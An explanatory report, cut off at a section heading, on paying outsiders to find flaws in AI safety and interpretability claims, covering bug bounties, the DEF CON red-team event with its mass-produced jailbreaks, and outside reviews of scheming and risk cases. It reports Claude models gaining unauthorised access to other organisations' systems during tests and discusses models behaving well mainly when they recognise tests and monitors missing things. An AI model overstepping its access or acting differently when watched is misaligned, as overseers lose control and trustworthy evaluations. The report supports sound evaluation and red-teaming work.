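# Bounties for finding flaws in AI safety and interpretability claims

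## How bug bounties work and what AI developers claim

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation promises to anyone who finds and reports a security flaw in its software. Google, the US Department of Defense, Starbucks and hundreds of others use them, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that studies harm from automated systems. The organisation offering the money is the sponsor, and a person or team that looks for flaws in the hope of earning it is a finder.

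*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an early period in which software vendors and outside security researchers treated each other as opponents. Bug bounties grew out of that conflict. They pay researchers for finding flaws and give companies time to repair them before the public hears of them.

AI developers and researchers also publish claims that outsiders might want to check. For example, a company may say that its model rarely helps with dangerous requests, or a research team may say that it has found the part of a model that does a certain job. Few outsiders earn anything by showing that such a claim is false. Since 2018, various people have proposed offering bounties for problems in AI systems. Understanding how the original bug bounties work helps in judging whether bounties could also work for claims.

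### One bug report, from submission to publication

On 22 April 2025, a researcher known as Micky reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome runs web pages' code inside a sandbox, an isolated process with limited access to the rest of the computer, and the flaw let an attacker escape it. Micky's demonstration escaped the sandbox and opened the computer's calculator 70 to 80% of the time, as Kovacs reported in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* (2025).

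Up to this point, the finder has worked without pay. In its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, asks for a minimal working example, numbered steps to reproduce the problem, and the exact version of the browser. A report that only points to suspicious-looking code, without a demonstration, earns a reduced reward or none.

The reports then go through triage, which picks out those worth a full review. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes a security engineer, helped by some automation, who tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity, works out which versions it affects and passes it to a developer. The sponsor pays for all of this, including the time spent on worthless reports. Many sponsors hand part of the work to HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others and sells triage as an extra. According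 to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent now looks at each new report first, usually within 5 to 15 minutes, and can close some without a human. HackerOne also scores finders. According to its *Report States*, a finder gains seven reputation points when the sponsor resolves a reported flaw, loses five for a report with no reproducible problem, and loses ten for spam. Such penalties have limits. In October 2026, Google paused product reports in a separate bounty for its open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, as Keverenge described in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026).

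During triage the engineer also checks whether the report is a duplicate, meaning that someone else has already reported the flaw. Google pays only for the earliest report that contains enough to reproduce the bug. Someone who reports the same bug a day later gets nothing, so finders bear the loss from duplicated work. Some sponsors are less strict. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, tells staff in its internal handbook, *HackerOne Process*, to pay a later finder the difference if the new report shows that the flaw is worse than the first one suggested.

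The size of a bounty depends on how severe the flaw is. GitLab calculates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether an attacker can use it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and what they could read or change. Chrome relies more on judgement. A panel from its security team weighs the possible harm, the quality of the report and whether the finder supplied a fix. The panel gave Micky $250,000, the maximum for a sandbox escape. Google's largest reward in 2024 had been $110,000.

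Bounty programs also differ in when they pay. Chrome's panel considers a report only after developers have fixed the bug, so the finder has to wait for the sponsor's engineers. Their time is a further cost to the sponsor. GitLab pays part of the reward at triage and may pay the rest after 30 days, even if the fix isn't finished. Users have no part in this arrangement but remain at risk until the fix reaches them, which in Micky's case took until mid-May.

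The last stage is disclosure. Chrome normally opens a report to the public 14 weeks after developers mark the bug as fixed, which gives people time to update. Cimpanu covered Micky's find in *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* on 11 August 2025. The finder has to keep quiet until disclosure and may also give up money, since Chromium acknowledges that brokers who buy flaws for use in attacks may offer more than Google does. Finders in other programs may have to keep quiet for longer. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* tells them to get the sponsor's approval before they publish anything, and a sponsor can switch disclosure off.

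Google and Micky could haggle over much of this process, but anyone with the right version of Chrome could run the demonstration and see whether the calculator opened.

### Audits, red teams and prizes

Bounties are one of several ways to pay people to find out whether a system is as good as its makers think. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims, describes the main others. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a developer's conduct or systems against a set of principles, a regulation or the developer's own claims. The auditor can see private material that the public cannot, and is paid whatever the result. It can also list what it examined and found no problems with, whereas a bounty produces only the reports that people chose to send.

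A red team is a group that plays the attacker and tries to break a system. Its members are often employees, though developers also invite outside experts or hire crowds of temporary workers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six such exercises and found that the organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half. They also found that crowdworkers short of time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. People seeking bounties could easily do the same, because they earn nothing for a hard search that fails.

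A bounty's advantage over both is independence, since a salaried tester is judging an employer's product. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, gives no figures on how much this conflict of interest distorts results. But Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR AI, told the study's author that avoiding bad incentives was among the largest benefits of bounties.

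Some prizes reward progress rather than the discovery of flaws. Martian, a company that studies how AI models work internally, offers $1 million for research that makes interpretability methods more general, more useful, more complete or easier to apply to large models. Someone who showed that a well-known result was wrong might also win if the work included a stronger test for future results, but none of the money depends on a particular claim being false.

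### Safety claims and interpretability claims

A safety claim is a published statement that a system's harmful behaviour, or the risk from it, stays within some limit. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for instance, it said the model was 82% less likely than the earlier GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure depends on which requests OpenAI tried and what it counted as a response. Developers often put claims like this in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly.

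An interpretability claim states what some internal part of a model represents or does. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of the model's parts that together carry out one task.

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a group of components, some of which detect that "John" has already appeared twice while others copy the remaining name into the answer. Martian cites this fairly precise interpretability claim as an example of how narrow the field's successes are, because it explains sentences built on a fixed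 template but not how a model works out who "she" is in ordinary prose. The circuit can therefore be a correct account of the template but a wrong account of the wider skill, so it matters a lot which one somebody claimed to explain.

Features are hard to find because a single unit in a model tends to respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a mixture of a few items from a very long list, then rebuilds the original numbers from that mixture. ("Sparse" refers to the few items in use at any moment, and an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input.) Researchers label an item by looking at which texts activate it, and each label is in effect a small interpretability claim. Martian points to autoencoders with millions or tens of millions of these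 items, or features, that still cover only part of one model. Later sections discuss whether the labels survive testing.

### From software bugs to AI

The first proposals to pay outsiders for finding faults in AI concerned bias, meaning systematic errors that treat some groups of people unfairly. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, trace the idea to two articles from 2018. Brundage and colleagues widened it in 2020 to "bias and safety bounties". They argued that people with no tie to a developer had little reason to look for problems and no formal way to report them, and they recommended that developers run trials of bounties. They wrote that bounties would make it more likely that someone would verify or refute developers' claims about their systems. In a footnote, they suggested that a model card could include a public offer to pay people who find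 problematic behaviour that the card doesn't mention.

They qualified the comparison with software, noting that computer security had norms for handling newly found flaws and AI had none, that some properties might stay hidden despite a bounty, and that too few people might be capable of finding flaws for a bounty to give much assurance. They also thought a sponsor might reasonably pay for the discovery of a flaw that nobody could fix, because accurate documentation is useful to users in itself. This would be odd for a software company but is natural for a bounty on claims, since a sponsor can correct a false statement without fixing the model.

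Twitter (2021) ran the first trial, which it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition. Users had complained that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and Twitter had studied the tool, published its analysis and partly withdrawn the tool. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, it gave entrants the model and code and asked them to find harms that its analysis had missed. Four judges scored the entries using a rubric that awarded points for factors including the kind of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants received nothing.

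Critics mostly objected to what Twitter had opened to testing and how it scored entries. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, whom Kucenko and colleagues quote, called the cropping tool "relatively unimportant" compared with the closed systems that ranked posts and targeted advertisements. The Algorithmic Justice League objected that awarding points for the number of people affected would steer entrants away from harms to small groups, and that Twitter never published the winners' scores. Entrants could show what the tool did to a picture, but how bad that was depended on the rubric.

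The League's objections come from a 2022 report by Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, which drew on interviews with people who run security bounties. It warned that a bounty is of little use to an organisation without the internal capacity to assess and act on the reports it receives. It also found that bounty platforms, which depend on sponsors' fees, tend to favour sponsors when deciding whether a report can be made public. The report lists a programme by the security company Corellium that looked for mobile software whose privacy protections fell short of the vendor's claims. This is probably the closest early precedent for a bounty on a claim.

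OpenAI tried a looser approach in 2022, a contest for feedback on ChatGPT. The contest received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credit for OpenAI's services. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and blamed this mainly on mistakes in how the contest was set up.

Patrick Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities nonetheless supported more trials. He estimated that each programme would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of a project manager's time. He preferred a design in which an independent body would define a threshold for dangerous capability and pay up to $1 million to anyone who showed that a publicly available model crossed it. He expected safety bounties to help AI less than bug bounties help software, because faults in AI models are harder to fix quickly. He also warned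 that the risks grow as models become more capable, because a finder who tries to elicit dangerous behaviour from a strong model may succeed and may leak sensitive details. He proposed reviewing each year whether public testing was still safe, and stopping if it was not. Models have become much more capable since he wrote in 2023, so his warning applies more strongly now.

Organisations were slow to adopt bias bounties at first. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five programmes, all American, and Twitter was still the only company that had held one on its own AI tool. The largest prize pool they recorded, $24,000 from the US Department of Defense, is less than a tenth of what Google paid Micky for one bug. AI developers have since set up their own bounties, mostly for ways around their models' safeguards.

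The gap in money is easier to close than the gap in agreed standards for what counts as a flaw. Google and Micky agreed beforehand that a web page must not be able to start programs on a visitor's computer, so demonstrating that one could was enough to prove the flaw. Statements in model cards and labels on features seldom come with an agreed list of observations that would make them false, so it is unclear whether a tool built for software faults can test them.

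## What counts as a flaw in a safety claim

Google's rule for the Chrome sandbox has no exceptions, so Micky's demonstration refuted it even though the escape didn't work every time. Developers can rarely promise that a language model will never break a rule. Its output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

How to refute a safety claim depends on which of four forms it takes. If a developer says that a system never does something, one counterexample is enough. If the developer says that the system does it at most 1% of the time, a finder needs a sample. Other claims give a cause, for example that a chatbot refuses to give advice on weapons because a filter catches the request. Testing this kind of claim requires an intervention, such as switching the filter off. If the chatbot still refuses just as often, the stated cause is wrong, even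 though the refusals are real. Claims about mechanisms inside a model, which a later section covers, also require interventions. Finally, a developer may say that the overall risk from a system is low. Hardly any single observation short of a catastrophe contradicts this, so a critic has to find a flaw in the argument for it.

Finders and sponsors can easily interpret a safety claim differently. A finder who reads "rarely" as "never" will submit one bad answer from a model and expect a bounty.

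### Testing a failure rate

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of requests of some kind. A finder draws 200 such requests at random and the model fails on 8. If the true rate were 1%, the highest the claim allows, 200 requests would produce two failures on average. The chance of k or more failures in n independent trials, each with a chance p of failing, is

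P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. For n = 200, p = 0.01 and k = 8 this comes to about 0.1%, so either something very unlikely has happened or the claim is false. Four failures would be much weaker evidence. That is still twice the claimed rate, but a true claim would produce four or more about 14% of the time.

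A single hand-picked failure doesn't show that a claim of a 1% failure rate is false. Even if the claim is true, 200 random requests have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure, and the finder can keep trying until one appears.

The sample also has to come from the requests the claim is about. If a developer's figure describes ordinary users, 200 prompts written to defeat the safeguards can't refute it, however many succeed, nor can 200 ordinary prompts refute a figure about attackers. This is one reason outsiders would struggle to test OpenAI's 82% figure for GPT-4.

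Bounties can attract mistaken reports because many people search at once and only the lucky ones submit their results. If 495 people each ran a fair test of 200 requests on a true claim, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of them saw 8 or more failures. That person would have what looked like strong evidence against the claim, despite having done nothing wrong. A judge can deal with this by repeating the test on fresh requests before paying.

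### Generative Red Team 2

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Red Team 2, a trial held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The hackers tested OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens out harmful prompts and answers. The organisers wrote a new model card that combined test results with statements of what OLMo was for. They deliberately made its claims lofty and told a packed room that the hackers would fail to find flaws. Over the next two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

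The organisers asked for flaws, which they took to mean unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A flaw needs no attacker, unlike a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as the hole in Chrome's sandbox. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered. Whether such an episode reveals a flaw depends on what the developer had led people to expect. An attacker may also get one harmful answer out of a model whose developer never promised that this was impossible. That is a vulnerability of sorts, but it doesn't contradict the documentation.

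Participants got little guidance beyond a rubric with three criteria: significance (is this important?), evidence (do the data support it?) and consistency (does it conflict with the documentation?). A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety programme, judged the reports. It sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because the participant had produced one more instance of a known kind of failure rather than shown anything systematic. The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the failures and hide the rest, and spot checks caught several whose arguments did not match their own data. But participants could not mark answers as safe or unsafe in the software, so anyone who wanted to argue about a failure rate had to describe the count in free text. McGregor and colleagues think a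 labelling tool would have been the most valuable addition.

After half a day the organisers changed the rewards. AI Village, which hosted the event, gives the statistical reason in its *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. If a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs 100 guesses on average to find a bad answer, so finding one is easy and reveals little about where the model is systematically dangerous. The organisers therefore raised the main reward tenfold, to $500, for evidence that the model card needed changing. They also added a $50 reward for a single prompt that violated the card, so that newcomers could realistically earn something.

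The organisers then went back over every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards by disguising what the user wants. Participants could mass-produce these and claim $50 for each, and the panel soon received a large number of them. At the end of the first day it stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks, though a participant could still earn $500 by using them to demonstrate a more general failure.

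One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He then benefited from the $50 tier, but was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several conversations with the judges, he demonstrated systematic failures, which won him two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of everything the event paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments. This is plausible, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule about rewards.

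The amounts suggest that good reports were scarce. If the bonus and the smaller rewards came out of the same $7,400, at most ten of the 200 reports could have received $500.

Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without using a jailbreak. The organisers had described OLMo in the card as suited to all common uses of a language model, which could be taken to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The Allen Institute had disclaimed legal uses in another document, which the participants had not seen. The panel added the disclaimer to the card, but the model stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues had thought this kind of finding worth paying for even without a repair.

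While processing reports, the panel also discovered that it had misunderstood how the event's software handled harmful requests that WildGuard caught. The software sent these requests back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models, so they counted against the combined system but would not refute a claim about WildGuard alone. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should state their safety claims about the whole system that produces the final answer.

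The trial shows that people with no background in evaluating AI can learn within two days to produce evidence against a model card, given a lot of help from the judges. It is weaker evidence of how many flaws a bounty would find in a card meant to be accurate, because the organisers wrote this one to be easy to contradict.

### Claims too vague to violate

The organisers wrote a new card partly because the usual kind makes few claims that a participant could dispute. Developers mostly publish benchmark scores, which do not show how well the developer expects the model to perform or for which purposes. Even the new card was sparse. AI Village says it left out some statements deliberately, hoping that participants would find the omissions as well as the errors, and admits that "this is really hard".

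A sponsor that pays for every violated claim can save money by making vaguer claims. If the organisers had written only that OLMo may sometimes produce harmful or inaccurate answers, none of the 200 reports would have contradicted that claim. Paying for reports of omissions as well would weaken this incentive, but a judge would then have to decide what the developer should have mentioned, with no text to compare the behaviour against.

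McGregor and colleagues discuss a different remedy, in which developers list the uses they permit (an allowlist) instead of the uses they forbid (a denylist). With a denylist, people may use the model for anything the developer hasn't ruled out, and the developer adds to the list as problems appear, as OLMo's developers did with legal advice. With an allowlist, users should assume that any use not listed is unsupported.

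An allowlist suits a bounty better than a denylist because each entry is a positive claim. If a developer lists "summarising medical notes", it has to say how well the model does this, and a finder can collect the bounty by showing that it does worse. People would still misuse the model whatever the list contained, and the developer could leave out any use that looked risky, though customers could see how short the list was. An allowlist also conflicts with how companies present these models, as general tools for almost any task. McGregor and colleagues expect that some combination of the two lists will work best.

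### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in other industries have long had to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies.

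A safety case is useful to a critic because it breaks "the overall risk is low" into smaller claims, each resting on evidence or on further claims. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a step in this argument. The people who write a safety case are supposed to look for defeaters themselves and answer them. If they can't answer one, they should explain why they accept the remaining risk.

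*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) shows how much outside reviewers can accomplish. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

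Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little help from DeepMind. Much of the early trouble again came from vague wording. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its argument, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory people attach to it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

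The reviewers then challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees. The reviewers cited two cases in which nobody hid anything and the damage was still enormous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

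CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate sabotage, and that a saboteur may have more to conceal. Still, if one bad change can pass ordinary controls and do this much damage, DeepMind needed more than an analogy with employees to show that a saboteur would have to be exceptionally stealthy.

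The reviewers also found that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. A finder who reran the tests and got the same scores would not have checked whether the results carry over to real use.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers' safety cases often amount to showing that a finished model passed its tests, whereas aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. In one published example, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two. A finder could point out the missing argument without running the model. But a finder who sees only the finished model will have trouble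 finding faults in how the company developed it.

Refuting one step of a safety argument may not refute its conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of defeaters (reasons the argument could fail), many of which would defeat an argument that relied only on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. They weaken this safety case less because it also relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards.

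METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR found that a staff survey offered little support for this argument, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields.

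A sponsor offering a bounty on this kind of claim would have to decide how much to pay for a result like METR's. If it paid only for proof that the risk was high, almost nobody would collect. If it paid the same for any broken step, a miscounted survey answer would earn as much as a flaw in the central argument. Setting the reward by how much of the conclusion depends on the broken step would make more sense, but the sponsor can estimate that only if it has published the structure of the argument.

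### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised one of the risk estimates in the 186-page report from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The estimate was for misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. The table lists four of them, slightly reworded, and shows how a critic might attack each one.

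| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider could try | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Test released models on covert tasks | Tests of Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released |
| Severe misalignment that pervades a model and has escaped notice is very unlikely | Train an openly available model to be misaligned and see whether it passes similar checks | Training records and the transcripts behind Anthropic's own assessment |
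| Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations | Look for gaps in the published reasoning | Monitoring logs and examples of what the monitors missed |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Describe a plausible route to catastrophe that it left out | Details of how staff use the models |

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For a similar review in October 2025, METR had also received a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and interviewed key employees. Anthropic could veto the new review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions.

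METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because METR thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought the monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

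An outsider could have made a good part of the case about hidden misalignment from public material. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A finder who showed that a released model behaved well mainly when it recognised a test would have weakened the argument without Anthropic's help. The criticism of the monitoring, however, depended partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

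Some of the relevant evidence was hard even for Anthropic to find. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it found these by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. An outsider searching public material could not have found the fourth incident, whatever the size of the bounty.

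A precise claim can be just as hard to check from outside. Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. From numbers in that version, METR worked out that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A finder who obtained this number would still not have refuted the public claim, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Bounty rules would therefore need to cover statements that are accurate but misleading, as well as false ones.

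The verdict in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was again that the risk of catastrophe was low, though METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Readers can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

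Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publicly disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. A sponsor that did this could pay outsiders to look for flaws in the public steps and hire reviewers for the rest. Finders would know in advance which steps they could not test.

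## What higher rewards buy

A finder who has picked a claim to attack still has to decide whether the search is worth the time. Someone who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk should go ahead if

(chance of finding a flaw) × (chance of being first) × (chance of acceptance) × reward > cost of the search.

Suppose a finder expects a 20% chance of finding a flaw, then a 65% chance of reporting it before anyone else, then a 70% chance that the judge accepts the report. The finder's overall chance of earning the reward is the product of these, 9.1%. If the search takes 40 hours and the finder could earn $75 an hour elsewhere, it costs them $3,000. To break even on average, they need a reward of at least $3,000 ÷ 0.091, or about $33,000.

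Each $33,000 reward has to pay for about ten failed week-long searches as well as the successful one. Even after ten searches, a finder would have a 39% chance of having earned nothing. Few people can work for ten weeks on those terms, so many would want a larger reward or would prefer a salary.

Sponsors can also improve the odds by writing clearer rules. If that raised the chance of acceptance to 90%, a reward of about $25,600 would be enough. The cost of the search varies even more among finders. Someone who runs into a flaw while using a product has no search left to do and may need only two hours to write it up. At the same hourly rate, and with the same chances of being first and of acceptance, a $330 reward would cover that time.

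### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards for finding flaws in its websites and online services. These rewards had barely changed since 2013. The maximum rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed roughly the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal records to study how finders responded.

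They counted 957 distinct bugs that 487 people reported to Google between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared these with 367 bugs from 199 people in two other Google programmes, one for ways to abuse its products and one for its open-source software. Rewards in those programmes had stayed about the same since 2022, so a similar rise there would have suggested some cause other than money.

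After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more bugs a month than before, a rise of roughly 37%. The comparison programmes received about 11% more, which could easily have been chance. But a before-and-after average can mislead if reports were already climbing, so Wang and colleagues also fitted an equation to the monthly counts:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of bugs in a month. T counts months from July 2024, with negative numbers for earlier months, and D is 0 before July 2024 and 1 from then on. The terms α and β₀ describe the earlier level and trend, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. A jump in July would appear in β₁, and a change in the trend would appear in β₂. Statisticians call the search for a jump a regression discontinuity design and the search for a change in trend a regression kink design. The change in trend matters because a finder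 who starts looking in July may not find anything until October.

The estimated jump was 13 bugs a month (95% confidence interval about −3 to 29), and the trend steepened by an estimated 3.7 bugs a month (−0.6 to 8). Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with the higher rewards having no effect on the total. With six months of data after the change, only a very large effect would have been distinguishable from zero.

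Wang and colleagues also calculated the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. The elasticity was 0.206, with a 95% interval from 0.088 to 0.451, so a sponsor that doubled its average payment could expect about 20% more bugs. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, had already estimated a similar elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2, from HackerOne's data. Sponsors may raise rewards because they are receiving fewer reports, which would hide the effect of higher pay. Sridhar and Ng addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in pay unrelated to the supply of reports.

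Higher rewards had a much stronger effect on the number of top-quality reports. Google's reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as "high merit", and the elasticity for these was 1.34, so doubling the reward would more than double their number. The estimate in an earlier version of the study was 2.16, with an interval from 0.70 to 9.00, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

For bugs in the top tier, which covers the services where a flaw could do the widest damage, the earlier version gave an elasticity of 7.24. The interval was wide, from 2.20 to 32.44, because there were so few of these bugs. There were about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after, so the monthly average rose from 0.33 to 3.33. Even the bottom of the interval would be a strong response. However, Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, so reviewers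 may have put some bugs in the top tier that they would once have placed lower.

A sponsor that doubles a reward pays twice as much for the bugs it would have received anyway, and also pays for the new ones. Each extra bug costs (2 + 1/η) times the old reward, where η is the elasticity. That is nearly seven times the old reward at an elasticity of 0.206, and less than three times at 1.34. Raising every reward is therefore an expensive way to get more reports, and a sponsor would do better to raise only the rewards for the hardest flaws.

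These elasticities are rougher than they look because Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google actually paid. That average rises when finders send in better bugs, even if the reward for each kind of bug stays the same. In the two comparison programmes, it rose by 76% without any real change in the posted rewards. The overall elasticity is therefore probably too low.

The rise in the total may also have another cause. In October 2024, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have drawn people in. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared. This check is imperfect, because in December Google gave a large grant to a few of its best finders, which drew them away from their usual searches. Wang and colleagues also could not measure how many bugs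 there were to find or track what every other buyer was offering. The increase in top-tier and high-merit bugs is better supported, because it remained without the cloud bugs.

### Professional and incidental finders

Higher rewards could attract more bug finders, attract better ones, or get more work from those already taking part. In the six months after Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers did not rise, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Returning finders reported fewer bugs overall than before, but they accounted for much of the rise in high-value bugs.

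Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional finders, who treat the work as a major source of income, from incidental finders, who notice a bug while using Google's products or look for bugs as a hobby. Most finders are incidental. Under the entry condition, only the professionals would react much to a higher reward. An incidental finder who needs $330 to make a write-up worthwhile will send it in whether the reward is $500 or $1,500. A professional considering a 40-hour search with poor odds may not start until the reward passes $33,000.

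Earlier studies found the same uneven participation. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that most people who earned a reward from the Chrome or Firefox programmes earned only one. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) examined 2,504 people across 82 programmes. About 60% had earned only one bounty, while the most active fifth had earned 64% of all bounties.

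Hata and colleagues also surveyed seven of the most active finders. Those who moved among many programmes spent at most half a day on each bug. The three specialists, who concentrated on products such as Chrome and Firefox, typically spent several days, and one described a few hours of personal effort followed by days or weeks of computer time. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but all three specialists said they liked the organisation whose product they tested, and a sponsor can't buy that goodwill with higher rewards.

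It is unclear where Google's productive newcomers came from. They may have had better tools or put in more hours because of the money, or they may have left other companies' programmes. If they switched, part of Google's gain was offset by weaker security at those companies.

### Why finders move on

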